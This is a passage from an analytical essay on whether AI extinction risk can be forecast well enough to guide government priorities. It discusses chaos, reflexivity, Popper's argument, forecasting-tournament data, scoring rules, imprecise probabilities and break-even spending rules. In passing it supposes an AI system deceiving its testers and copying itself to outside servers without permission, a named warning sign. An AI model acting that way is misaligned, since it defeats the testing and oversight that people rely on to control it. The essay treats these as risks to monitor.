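The figure of 240 includes many rules that were easy to predict anyway, and a rule for blocks can be uninformative or have no shortcut itself. The 16 exceptions, which include rule 30, may still have coarse descriptions with larger blocks. More importantly, Israeli and Goldenfeld knew the exact rule for every cell and could check each coarse description against it, which nobody can do for a society. Their result refutes the general claim that irreducible details make all forecasting impossible, but it does not show that any particular coarse forecast about AI will work.

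### Two tests for a coarse forecast

These examples suggest two tests. First, the coarse quantity must evolve independently of the lost detail. Second, it must be relevant to the decision. The full blocks of rule 146 pass the first test but fail the second for nearly any purpose. The pond's 20.5% passes the first test if the coefficient is 4. It passes the second for an owner deciding whether to buy a bigger pond, but not for someone booking a fishing trip for week 40.

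A question can have only two possible answers and still not be coarse in the sense of the first test. Whether Sandy would hit New York depended on the details that the two weather models handled differently. Whether the pond will be more than half full in week 40 is just as hopeless to predict. To pass the first test, a forecaster needs a reason to think that the details average out or that something else controls the result. That reason might be a law, such as the conservation of energy, or a long record of similar cases. Since the forecaster's model may be wrong, the forecast should also hold under the other models that fit the evidence.

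Some features of climate can be predicted much further ahead than weather. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain in London on a given July day thirty years from now, because that depends on details of the atmosphere that forecasters lose track of within weeks. But they can say with great confidence that London's Julys will be warmer than its Januaries, because the angle of the sun controls the difference. Similarly, the planet's long-run average temperature depends mainly on how much energy arrives from the sun and how much escapes to space. Adding greenhouse gases reduces the amount that escapes, whatever the weather in the meantime.

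Some climate forecasts do not pass the first test so easily. Some models predict that global warming will cause a major system of Atlantic currents to collapse, while others that treat ocean mixing similarly do not. Frigg and colleagues single out a British project that tried to forecast details such as the temperature on London's hottest day in 2080. They consider such details especially vulnerable to model error. They add that this casts no doubt on the reality or risks of human-caused climate change, for which basic physics and observation provide evidence.

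The two tests often conflict. Average global temperature is among the safer things to forecast and is enough to support a policy of cutting emissions, but an engineer designing a town's drains needs to know about local downpours. Similarly, Frigg and colleagues can be sure that the pond's fullness will stay between 0 and 1, but they note that this is trivial. A forecaster can nearly always find something safe to predict by making the claim vaguer, but it may then be too vague to act on.

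In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) add that even an accurate probability may not help a decision-maker. A minister who hears that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether a particular policy would change that chance. They recommend conditional forecasts, such as comparisons of the outlook under two levels of investment. This makes the second test stricter, because a government choosing between flood walls and AI safety testing needs some idea of how large each danger is and how much each measure would reduce it.

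### When people react to the forecast

People, unlike a pond, change their behaviour in response to published forecasts about them. Social scientists call this reflexivity, and the house-price algorithms that influence the prices they predict are a small example. When this happens, the forecast becomes one of the details that the coarse quantity depends on, which threatens the first test. Sarma and colleagues list reflexivity among the limitations of current methods for forecasting artificial general intelligence.

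Accurate forecasts are sometimes possible despite reflexivity. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast, and every percentage point that an analyst announces adds half a point to the risk because customers withdraw their money. Announcing 10% would raise the risk to 15%, making the forecast wrong, but announcing 20% would raise it to exactly 20%. In 1954, Herbert Simon and, separately, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that such a forecast exists as long as people's response varies smoothly with the number announced. To find it, the analyst has to know how people will respond.

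The bank example also shows that an accurate forecast can do harm, since the announcement doubled the risk of failure. By contrast, if an official warns that a dam has a 30% chance of bursting and engineers then repair it, the warning was useful even though the dam will probably hold. The outcome doesn't contradict the forecast if the official meant "30% if nobody repairs it". Conditional forecasts like this avoid much of the problem, but critics can't check them simply by waiting to see what happens. This particularly affects forecasts of AI catastrophe, because the people who make them usually hope to prompt action to prevent it.

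The philosopher Karl Popper had a more fundamental objection to forecasting human history. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued roughly as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

The second premise rests on the idea that anyone who could work out today exactly what scientists will discover in ten years would have made the discovery today. Popper was attacking historicism, the view that social scientists should look for laws to predict the course of history, as astronomers use laws to predict eclipses.

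Popper said that his argument did not rule out every kind of social prediction. It applies to historical developments only insofar as new knowledge can influence them, and it allows conditional predictions, such as an economist's forecast that a cap on rents will lead to a shortage of flats.

Popper's argument also applies more to what a discovery will be than to whether somebody will make it. When the Human Genome Project began in 1990, its organisers planned to read the human genome within fifteen years. Nobody could say what the sequence would be, but the project finished in 2003. A forecaster may likewise have good reason, such as a measured trend, to expect more capable AI systems without knowing how engineers will build them. A breakthrough is much harder to forecast without a plan or a trend.

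Yampolskiy applies a version of the argument to AI itself. He reasons that if a person could accurately predict every decision of a system more intelligent than any human, they could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which is a contradiction. The proof has a gap, because someone could predict a machine's decisions by running a copy of it, without being clever. But the difficulty is real for people who have to rely on their own reasoning. Yampolskiy accepts that outcomes may be easier to predict than actions. For example, the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue knew that it would try to win without knowing which moves it would make.

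That forecast passes the first test because a strong player adjusts to whatever the opponent does, so many different games end in the same result. The forecast also depends on knowing the player's aim. Yampolskiy points out that people may know an advanced system's goal only in abstract terms, such as "make the world better", and that many ways of pursuing such a goal could be harmful. Someone who isn't sure of a system's goal can't use the chess example to forecast whether it will be dangerous.

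The critic can use Popper's argument, but not complexity alone, to distinguish AI from the other threats in the government's budget. How often a river floods depends little on what scientists will discover. The harm from a pandemic depends on it somewhat more, because researchers may find a vaccine. But the danger from advanced AI depends heavily on knowledge that nobody has yet about how to build such systems and how to control them. The argument therefore counts against a detailed story in which AI causes a catastrophe, and equally against a confident forecast that researchers will learn to control it in time.

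## Unreliable risk probabilities

Even without chaos or limits on computing power, a forecaster would need evidence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (July 2024) that estimates of extinction risk from AI have almost no evidence behind them. They agree that a 10% risk over a few decades would make AI a top priority for society, but they think nobody can justify that figure, or any other in the policy debate, to a sceptic. A forecaster could try to justify a figure by pointing to past cases, deriving it from a theory, or asking people to trust their judgement.

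### Past cases and theories

Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers. These drivers form a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the probability of a new one. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that an insurer's choice of whom to include might change the estimate by about 20%, leaving it accurate enough for insurance. Choosing a reference class is harder for political events. When people wondered in 2015 whether Greece would leave the eurozone, no country had ever left it. A forecaster could have compared the case with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency.

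People have compared extinction from AI with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or will lose control of it, which are the main sources of uncertainty. They describe the contrast with car accidents as one of degree, so there can be some evidence for a probability, even if not much.

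Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Humans have never experienced an asteroid impact large enough to wipe them out, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can relate an impact's energy to how often it occurs. They use this relationship to extrapolate to sizes that nobody has seen. Physics and data from nuclear tests then help them work out how big an impact would darken the skies and ruin farming worldwide.

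Extrapolation is much less safe when people are involved, as the blogger titotal shows in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. Researchers found that the death tolls of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years followed a power law, which looks like a straight line on a logarithmic graph. When titotal extends this line to the whole human population, he gets a three-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years. He advises readers not to take this estimate seriously, because the data cover three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation needs another seven. The exponent that sets the slope of the line also varied between 1.5 and 3 over the period, and across seven orders of magnitude that difference alone changes the estimate by a factor of about 30 billion.

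AI has no comparable record of deaths, and a record for today's systems would be weak evidence about future ones. Some forecasters have tried to estimate how much computation human-level AI would need by assuming that it needs about as much as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this far more tenuous than the asteroid model, and it doesn't address loss of control. *AI Survival Stories* (2026) instead classifies the ways in which humanity might survive and uses the classification to produce rough probabilities of destruction. The classification can help two people find out where they disagree, but someone still has to estimate the probabilities that go into it.

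Multiplying those numbers together can also introduce large errors. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He had assumed that Trump needed to survive six stages with a 50% chance at each, and 0.5^6 is about 1.6%. As titotal explains, Silver probably went wrong by ignoring the connection between stages, since a candidate who survives the early ones has a better chance in the later ones. Errors in the individual numbers also compound, so a forecaster who is too low by a factor of two at each of six steps ends up too low by a factor of 64.

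### The 2022 tournament

Forecasters rely on judgement when they have no past cases or theory to use. Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence about such judgements comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which they consider the best exercise of its kind. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Superforecasters have a record of accurate forecasts, mostly about politics and economics over short periods. Participants worked in teams, revised their forecasts over four stages and could win prizes for good written explanations. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill were meant to produce a consensus, but the two groups did not converge.

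In an account written with the institute, Hadshar gives the median estimates for AI. "Extinction" here means that AI reduces the human population below 5,000, and "catastrophe" means that it kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Group | Extinction by 2030 | Extinction by 2050 | Extinction by 2100 | Catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | 12% |
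| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | 2.13% |

Opinions also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 0.25% or less, and a quarter put it at 12% or more. Among superforecasters, a quarter put it at 1% or more, and a quarter gave estimates too small to tell from zero on the published graph. Few participants changed their minds over months of discussion, even though they could earn money by persuading others.

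The two groups disagreed mostly about what would happen once advanced AI exists, rather than how soon it will arrive. In a later survey, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence exists by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The gap shrank only from a factor of nine to a factor of six, although the wording of the two questions differed slightly. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the forecasters' written reasons showed the least sign of any quantitative model when they addressed what happens after such AI arrives.

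Nobody could check the long-range forecasts in time to award prizes, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will say. The median forecast for extinction by 2100 was 0.24% among the AI experts who did best at this and 0.088% among the best superforecasters. That might be a reason to trust lower numbers, although reciprocal scoring rewards a prediction of 3% if everyone in a group wrongly believes 3%. Hadshar also reports that superforecasters beat experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a small social group who often discuss forecasts with one another.

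The most worrying result came from a survey of 912 college graduates outside the tournament. Their median estimate of the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up, the researchers gave them examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. titotal attributes this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number that comes to mind. The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so we can't separate their effects, and experts may be harder to sway. But at least one of the two medians must be wrong by a huge factor.

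### Newer estimates and the meaning of agreement

The tournament's numbers date from 2022, and no later survey has asked the same kinds of people the same question. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median was 5%, but the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. For a study it published in March 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that a Harvard audience, asked a version of the researchers' question, had a median between 40% and 60% before the event began. People who choose to attend an event on existential risk are not a random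 sample, so this result shows how strongly an average depends on who is asked.

Estimates by named individuals differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01%, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by Roman Yampolskiy. It accepts that nobody has access to an objective probability, but argues that experts' subjective estimates are still important for setting priorities. Such estimates do show that many informed people are worried. Narayanan and Kapoor accept them as a signal of worry, but doubt that numbers convey it better than words. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the risk at only 15%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that people inside an AI lab can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas hardly anyone would board a plane with a 10% chance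 of crashing.

Even if estimates converged, they wouldn't necessarily be reliable. Narayanan and Kapoor warned that future forecasters might start from the tournament's published medians and adjust them only slightly. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) illustrates the danger with 241 language models' answers to the 2023 survey's question. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. Newer models' answers were closer together than older models'. Kauk does not treat the answers as independent judgements, since the models probably learned from published polls and other writing about AI. To the extent that the answers repeat the same sources, their agreement adds no evidence.

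Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that human estimates are also too high. Someone who believes AI will change the world is more likely to become an AI researcher, and people in the AI safety community can signal commitment by giving a high number. In the tournament, 42% of the experts had attended effective altruism meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. But biases can also push estimates down. People tend to assume that the future will resemble the present, and some avoid frightening information. Narayanan and Kapoor leave reasons for underestimation out of their essay because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That may be fair in a policy dispute, but it doesn't show whether the estimates are too high or too low overall.

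### Can a track record replace an explanation?

People sometimes trust a forecaster who can't explain an estimate but has often been right. Narayanan and Kapoor object that a good record on elections is little evidence of skill at forecasting extinction, and that nobody would survive to score a correct forecast of it. They also argue, using a calculation, that scoring rules barely penalise people who overestimate very unlikely events.

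Narayanan and Kapoor compare two hypothetical forecasters on events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Forecaster F always knows and reports the true probability. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G gives a one-in-a-million event a 1% chance. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened, and higher scores are better. Someone who forecasts a 90% chance of rain scores ln 0.9, or about −0.11, if it rains, and ln 0.1, or about −2.30, if it doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G, or about a trillion under the Brier score, which uses the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. They conclude that consistent overestimation of such small risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

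Narayanan and Kapoor's result depends on an inefficient test. F and G forecast different events, so one of them may get an easier set, and this luck affects their scores far more than the tiny difference in skill. In addition, 99% of the events have a probability above 1%, where F and G behave identically. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave out constant factors, which raise the first figure to about two billion, so they were, if anything, too optimistic about this particular test.

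A sensible examiner would give both forecasters the same events and choose only unlikely ones. Let ε be G's floor, 0.01, and let p be the true probability of an event, spread evenly between 0 and ε. If the event doesn't happen, F beats G by about ε − p. If it does happen, F loses to G by ln(ε/p). F's average gain on one event is therefore about

ε − p − p ln(ε/p).

Averaged over all values of p, the three terms are ε, ε/2 and ε/4, so the gain is ε/4. The variance, which measures how much luck affects the result, is also about ε/4, the average of p ln²(ε/p). After N events, F's expected lead is Nε/4 and its standard deviation is the square root of Nε/4. For a 95% chance of being ahead, the expected lead must be 1.645 standard deviations, so Nε/4 must be 1.645², or about 2.7. That gives N ≈ 10.8/ε, or about 1,100 events.

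Chance gives F many small gains and a few large losses, and allowing for this raises the figure to about 1,400. The Brier score requires a similar number of events. So few are enough because G's forecasts imply about 11 occurrences in 1,100 events, while the true probabilities imply five or six. F will probably also be ahead after the first few events, but only because nothing has happened yet, and someone who put every event at zero would be ahead as well. If F and G forecast the same events but most of these are ordinary, only one in a hundred helps to distinguish the two forecasters, and the number needed rises to about 110,000. Lowering the floor from 1% to 0.01% also raises it to about 110,000, even if all the events are unlikely.

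An examiner can catch a forecaster who habitually gives 1% to much less likely events by asking about coups, bank failures and plane crashes in many countries over several years. Forecasts of extinction from AI can't be tested this way, because extinction can happen only once. The examiner could ask about smaller accidents instead, such as whether an AI failure will kill someone at a particular hospital next year. But the calculation treats the events as independent, and if hundreds of hospitals use the same model, one defect could cause accidents in many of them at once. In that case 1,100 questions would provide much less information than the formula assumes. A forecaster who did well on them might also have no special insight into how people could lose control of a superintelligent system. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong about tail risks in general but probably right about extinction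 from AI, which has no reference class.

They also argue that the logarithmic score encourages exaggeration, since a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty. In their view, someone with a wide range of estimates should rationally report the higher end. Strictly, they should report the average. If a forecaster thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million, the average is about 0.5%. This may look inflated because it is 5,000 times the lower figure, but it is also the right number for calculating an expected loss.

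Track records are much more useful for AI milestones, such as benchmark results or effects on the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of these because the events are neither unique nor very rare, so a forecaster can build up a record, but they worry about how the milestones are defined. More than 1,300 people on the forecasting platform Metaculus put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but didn't think it meant much for policy, because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams. The tournament also included dozens of shorter-range questions, but answering those well shows skill at forecasting capabilities rather than extinction.

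### Justification in public

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that it is illegitimate for a democratic state to limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that bans companies from releasing AI models openly must be able to explain why to the people who lose out, and it can't do this if the forecaster can't explain the forecast. Someone who quotes odds on a horse race doesn't have to explain them, because anyone can decline the bet.

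This claim could be true even if the estimates were accurate. If a forecaster had been right about a thousand unlikely events but could never say why, that record would be strong evidence, but citizens would still have no reasoning to examine. A philanthropist, by contrast, is free to spend their own money on AI safety because of a hunch, even if the evidence is weak. Narayanan and Kapoor say that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers, and object only to the use of these estimates in public policy.

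The legitimacy claim is strongest against bans. It is weaker against moving part of an existing disaster budget to safety testing, which restricts nobody's freedom, although taxpayers can still ask for reasons. By the same reasoning, people who never agreed to the risk could demand a justification from a company building a system that might kill them, and "nobody can estimate the probability" would be a weak answer. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of justification on those who want restrictions, so they need to explain why limiting a developer's freedom requires more justification than exposing everyone else to an unknown risk.

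### What the numbers can still do

Defenders of risk forecasts reply that a probability can be useful even if nobody can verify it, partly because it exposes contradictions. Suppose a sceptic puts extinction from AI at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. They also say that such an attack would raise their estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. These numbers can't all be right, because the attack scenario alone contributes 1% of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the original estimate. Vague phrases such as "extremely unlikely" and "I'd be more worried" would have hidden the contradiction.

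Forecasts can also show how opinion changes as news arrives. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, commentators disagreed about whether it would happen. The crowd forecast on Metaculus was 34% on 15 December 2021, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February, less than two weeks before the invasion. Narayanan and Kapoor criticise the tournament because repeating it might produce different numbers, but defenders see such changes as part of the value of forecasting. Both can be right, depending on what caused the change. In Ukraine, forecasters could observe troop movements, and they learned the outcome within weeks. If estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI rise over the next year, it may be hard to tell whether forecasters learned something about the danger or just became more anxious.

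The defenders make a stronger case when they recommend forecasting exercises to identify precursors, events that would make a catastrophe more likely or show that it was approaching. A group that can't agree whether the risk is 0.1% or 20% may still agree that an AI system copying itself to outside servers without permission would be a bad sign. A government can watch for such an event without first settling the probability of extinction.

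A reader pointed out another weakness in the comments on the essay. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can estimate the risk, then write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. The reader asked how anyone could be confident of this if the probabilities are too unreliable to support restrictions. The objection is sound, because the lack of evidence undermines a claim that the risk is negligible as much as an estimate of 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor can still oppose restrictions on grounds of legitimacy, or give separate evidence that restrictions do harm, which they promised for a later essay. They also favour policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The reader agreed, but added that the policies should also do some good if the risk is high.

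Narayanan and Kapoor later developed a view of AI as a "normal technology" that spreads gradually. According to daily.dev's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they attribute their disagreement with the more alarmed "AI 2027" camp to different assumptions about how technology changes society. If that is right, more rounds of estimates are unlikely to resolve the disagreement.

Another reader of the 2024 essay asked which preventive efforts a probability of AI catastrophe should exclude. Scientists can calculate the risk of an asteroid impact assuming nobody tries to deflect the asteroid. But people build AI, and companies try to make their products controllable as part of ordinary business, so "the risk if nobody does anything about it" has no clear meaning. The reader concluded that probabilities are useless here, which goes too far because conditional forecasts of the kind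 Sarma and colleagues recommend don't require anyone to imagine a world in which nobody cares about safety. Still, two experts who put the probability at 3% and 20% may be assuming different efforts to prevent the catastrophe.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

If the evidence can't support a single number, a forecaster might give a range, which philosophers call an imprecise probability. On one version of this proposal, the range should widen as events become less like anything that has happened before. A forecaster might put the chance of heads at 49% to 51% for a coin that has been tossed 10,000 times, but at 20% to 80% for a bent coin that nobody has tossed. The argument is that intuitions are only as reliable as the process that produced them. Election forecasters regularly find out whether they were right, but nobody gets such feedback on forecasts of extinction from AI.

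This proposal fits Narayanan and Kapoor's remark that the difference between car accidents and AI is one of degree, and it avoids a sharp division between events that should be given a probability and events that shouldn't. But the forecaster still has to choose where the range begins and ends. Nobody knows how far success in forecasting familiar events carries over to unfamiliar ones, so two people could accept the proposal and choose very different ranges. Some supporters also refuse to name a best guess within the range, since that would bring back the precision they wanted to avoid. Ranking threats with such ranges is another problem.

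*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends a more formal method. If you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, your "Belief" in rolling a star is 1/6, because only one side definitely has one. The "Plausibility" of a star is 4/6, because up to four sides could have one. The gap comes from ignorance of the hidden sides. If you assume that they resemble the sides you have seen, the probability of a star is 1/3.

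Two experts can give the same probability of an AI catastrophe even if one knows far less than the other. One who says 25% might have 25% certainty that a catastrophe will happen, 75% certainty that it won't, and no ignorance. Another might have 0.1% certainty that it will happen, 0.3% certainty that it won't, and 99.6% ignorance. Lohn's formula ignores the unknown part and divides the certainty of catastrophe by the total certainty, so it gives 25% in both cases. But the second expert could just as reasonably split the unknown part evenly between the two outcomes, which would give 49.9%. With so little evidence, the second expert's probability depends almost entirely on how they treat ignorance.

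Combining experts' estimates brings the same difficulty. Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% confident of a catastrophe. If the rest of each answer is ignorance, and their evidence is independent, their combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%, and the Plausibility is 100%. If the rest is confidence that no catastrophe will happen, Belief drops to 3% or 4.2%, depending on the rule for handling conflict. So an analyst who doesn't ask what the experts meant could get a Belief anywhere from 3% to 32%. Lohn acknowledges that different rules can produce strange and varied results, and that experts' judgements about their own evidence may be no more accurate than their probabilities. He advises policymakers to keep asking for the probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one.

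## Prioritisation: how much must a forecast say to rank threats?

According to premise 3, a government can't rank one threat above others without an accurate forecast of it. If an expert puts the risk of an AI catastrophe between 0.1% and 5%, most people wouldn't call that an accurate forecast. But the government may still be able to use that range, depending on what it is considering doing and what else it could buy with the money.

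### Watching, researching, preparing and restricting

A government that worries about advanced AI has at least four options:

- It can *watch* the threat, for example by paying a small team to record AI accidents and test new models.
- It can *research* the threat, for example by funding work on how to detect an AI system that deceives its testers.
- It can *prepare*, for example by giving an agency the staff and legal powers to shut down a data centre at short notice.
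- It can *restrict* an activity, for example by banning companies from training models above a certain size.

Watching for a threat requires little more than a plausible account of how it might arise, because a mistaken worry costs only a few salaries. Research also requires a question that researchers have some chance of answering. A government preparing for a disaster needs some idea of what form it would take and how much damage it could do, since the same staff could be getting ready for something else. A ban requires the most evidence because it takes something away from people who may not share the worry, and they could lose years of work before the government admits a mistake.

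Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this scale in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They think a forecast needs less justification when the policy's stakes are lower, as when a government prepares for economic disruption.

### The break-even rule

The cost of a measure determines how probable a disaster must be to justify it. Let p be the probability of the disaster, L the loss it would cause, C the cost of the measure and r the share of the loss that the measure would avert. On average the measure saves p × L × r, so it is worth its cost if

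p > C / (L × r).

Suppose a disaster would cause £2,000 million of damage and a £10 million measure would avert half of it. The threshold probability, at which the measure breaks even, is 10 / (2,000 × 0.5), or 1%. If experts put the probability of disaster between 2% and 30%, the government should pay, because even at 2% the measure averts £20 million of damage on average. If they put it between 0.01% and 5%, the measure could avert anything from £100,000 to £50 million on average, so the forecast doesn't show whether it is worth funding.

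A forecast can settle whether to adopt a measure if its whole range falls on one side of the threshold, even if the range is wide. A range from 0.001% to 0.5% is enough to reject the measure, although its ends differ by a factor of 500. A narrower range, from 0.9% to 1.1%, leaves the choice open because it spans the threshold. Premise 3 is therefore too strong as a general claim, though it may still be true of a particular choice.

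The rule also helps explain why the four options need different evidence. These figures are invented, and all concern the same £2,000 million disaster.

| Option | Cost | Share of loss averted | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | £0.2 million | 10% | 0.1% |
| Researching | £2 million | 20% | 0.5% |
| Preparing | £10 million | 50% | 1% |
| Restricting | £360 million | 90% | 20% |

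Watching prevents harm only if someone acts on the warning, so its 10% threshold depends on what the government does next. The 20% threshold for restricting accounts only for costs and benefits, so even if the probability were 30%, the government would still owe an explanation to the people the ban would hurt.

With a fixed budget, the rule sets the threshold too low because the money has other uses. If spending £10 million on flood walls would save £30 million on average, the measure has to save more than £30 million on average, which raises the threshold from 1% to 3%. The range of 2–30% no longer settles the choice because it includes probabilities both below and above 3%.

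A range that straddles the threshold can be a good reason to pay for research. Suppose the government thinks the probability is equally likely to be 0.01% or 5%. If it has to decide now, it should buy the £10 million measure, for an average net gain of about £15 million. If a study first showed which figure is right, the government would buy the measure only at 5%, and the average net gain would rise to £20 million. The study is therefore worth up to about £5 million. But it has to produce an answer, and the 2022 forecasting tournament failed to produce one for extinction from AI.

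### Ranking threats and ranking measures

Suppose threat A has a probability between 0.1% and 5% and would cause a loss of 1,000, while threat B has a probability between 10% and 20% and would cause a loss of 20. A might be an AI catastrophe and B a serious flood, though the numbers are again invented. Multiplying probability by loss gives an expected loss of 1–50 for A and 2–4 for B. Either threat could have the larger expected loss, so the forecasts don't determine which ranks higher.

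A's expected loss is above 4 over most of the range, which isn't enough to justify putting A first. The loss is above 4 whenever A's probability is above 0.4%, which covers 94% of the distance from 0.1% to 5%, or 65% on the logarithmic scale people often use for small probabilities. Treating either figure as the probability that A is the larger threat assumes that all parts of the range are equally likely on the corresponding scale, which the experts never said.

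Now suppose the government has a sum of money that would remove either 1% of A's expected loss or 20% of B's. The gain is 0.01–0.5 from spending on A and 0.4–0.8 from spending on B. Spending on A can do better only if A's probability is above 4% and B's is below 12.5%. The government therefore has a fairly strong reason to spend on B, even though it doesn't know which threat is larger and A may be far worse. To divide a budget, it needs to rank measures, and a ranking of threats is neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

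This distinction also helps the critic, because the government now has to know how well each measure works. Engineers can estimate how much water a wall will hold back, but the philosopher Andreas Mogensen doubts that anyone can do the same for efforts to prevent human extinction. In *Maximal cluelessness* (2019), he writes that there is no good evidence that such efforts achieve their ultimate aims, and that none is on the way. If the money might remove anywhere from 0.1% to 10% of A's expected loss, the gain from spending it on A ranges from 0.001 to 5, and the comparison with B is again unresolved.

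The government can also split the money between threats. The first million pounds spent on testing AI models may uncover the most obvious defects, while the hundredth million may uncover very little, so it may still be worth spending the first few million on a threat that doesn't justify the whole budget.

When ranges overlap, a government needs a rule for choosing. Mogensen favours the *maximality rule*, under which an option is acceptable unless some other option has a higher expected value under every probability in the range. The government may then spend on either A or B, since each has the higher expected value under some of the probabilities. Under a more cautious rule, which he calls Γ-maxmin, the government compares the options by their lowest expected values and picks B, because 0.4 is more than 0.01. Mogensen thinks it unreasonable to require everyone to be that pessimistic.

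His preferred rule, maximality, also has a drawback. Suppose the probability of a wet winter could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. One bet pays £15 if the winter is dry and loses £10 if it is wet, and a second bet does the reverse. Anyone who takes both is certain to make £5, but maximality lets people refuse each bet in turn. Similarly, officials who judge programmes one at a time could reject two that together would be certain to help.

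### How the UK ranks its risks

The UK government ranks threats by likelihood and impact in its National Security Risk Assessment, which underlies the public National Risk Register. The assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years ahead and risks with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year, according to Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They argue that these limits exclude the kind of novel, uncertain risk that advanced AI poses. They also report that both documents treat AI as a long-term influence on other risks rather than as a possible emergency in its own right.

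The two limits affect AI differently. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100, spread evenly over the 78 years from 2022, is about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is above the floor. Their median of 0.0001% for extinction by 2030 is roughly 1 in 8 million a year, far below the floor. So a forecaster who thinks the long-term risk is well above the floor could still agree that extinction from AI doesn't belong in a two-year assessment. Such an assessment can be sensible for deciding what to stockpile this winter, but it is a poor guide to threats that take ten years to prepare for.

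Whether a risk meets a likelihood floor also depends on how officials divide up the risks, because a broad category can meet the floor even when none of the specific scenarios within it does. If officials list 20 ways AI could cause a disaster, each with a likelihood of one in a million a year, every item falls below the floor. But if no two can happen together, their combined likelihood is 1 in 50,000 a year, which is above it.

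The UK's experience with pandemics shows that ranking a threat highly does not guarantee suitable preparations. Mengesha and colleagues write that an influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but that the preparations did not allow for people spreading a disease without symptoms, as they did with COVID-19. They conclude that this made the response ineffective, a sweeping judgement on a response that had many parts. But the preparations were poorly suited to COVID-19, since asking people to stay at home when they feel ill works much less well if healthy-looking people are infectious.

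The coarse forecast was right, since a pandemic was a serious danger and one arrived. The ranking gave officials a good reason to prepare for pandemics, but no reason to assume that the next one would behave like influenza. An official review later recommended planning for a wider range of scenarios, but adding scenarios doesn't help much if they are all alike. Of the 15 scenarios the US government used for national emergency planning, 12 involved terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues instead propose capability-based planning, which starts from what a government must be able to do in many different emergencies.

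### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

A likelihood floor at least stops a government from chasing every imaginable disaster. Without one, the break-even threshold falls towards zero as the loss grows. If a catastrophe would kill all eight billion people and the government values each life at £2 million, the loss is £16,000 trillion. A £10 million measure that halved the expected loss would break even at a probability of about 1 in 800 million. No £10 million measure is likely to be that good. If it removed only a millionth of the expected loss, the threshold would be about 1 in 1,600. A case for action therefore needs an estimate of r, the share of the expected loss removed, as well as the size of the loss, because the threshold differs by a factor of 500,000 between these two examples.

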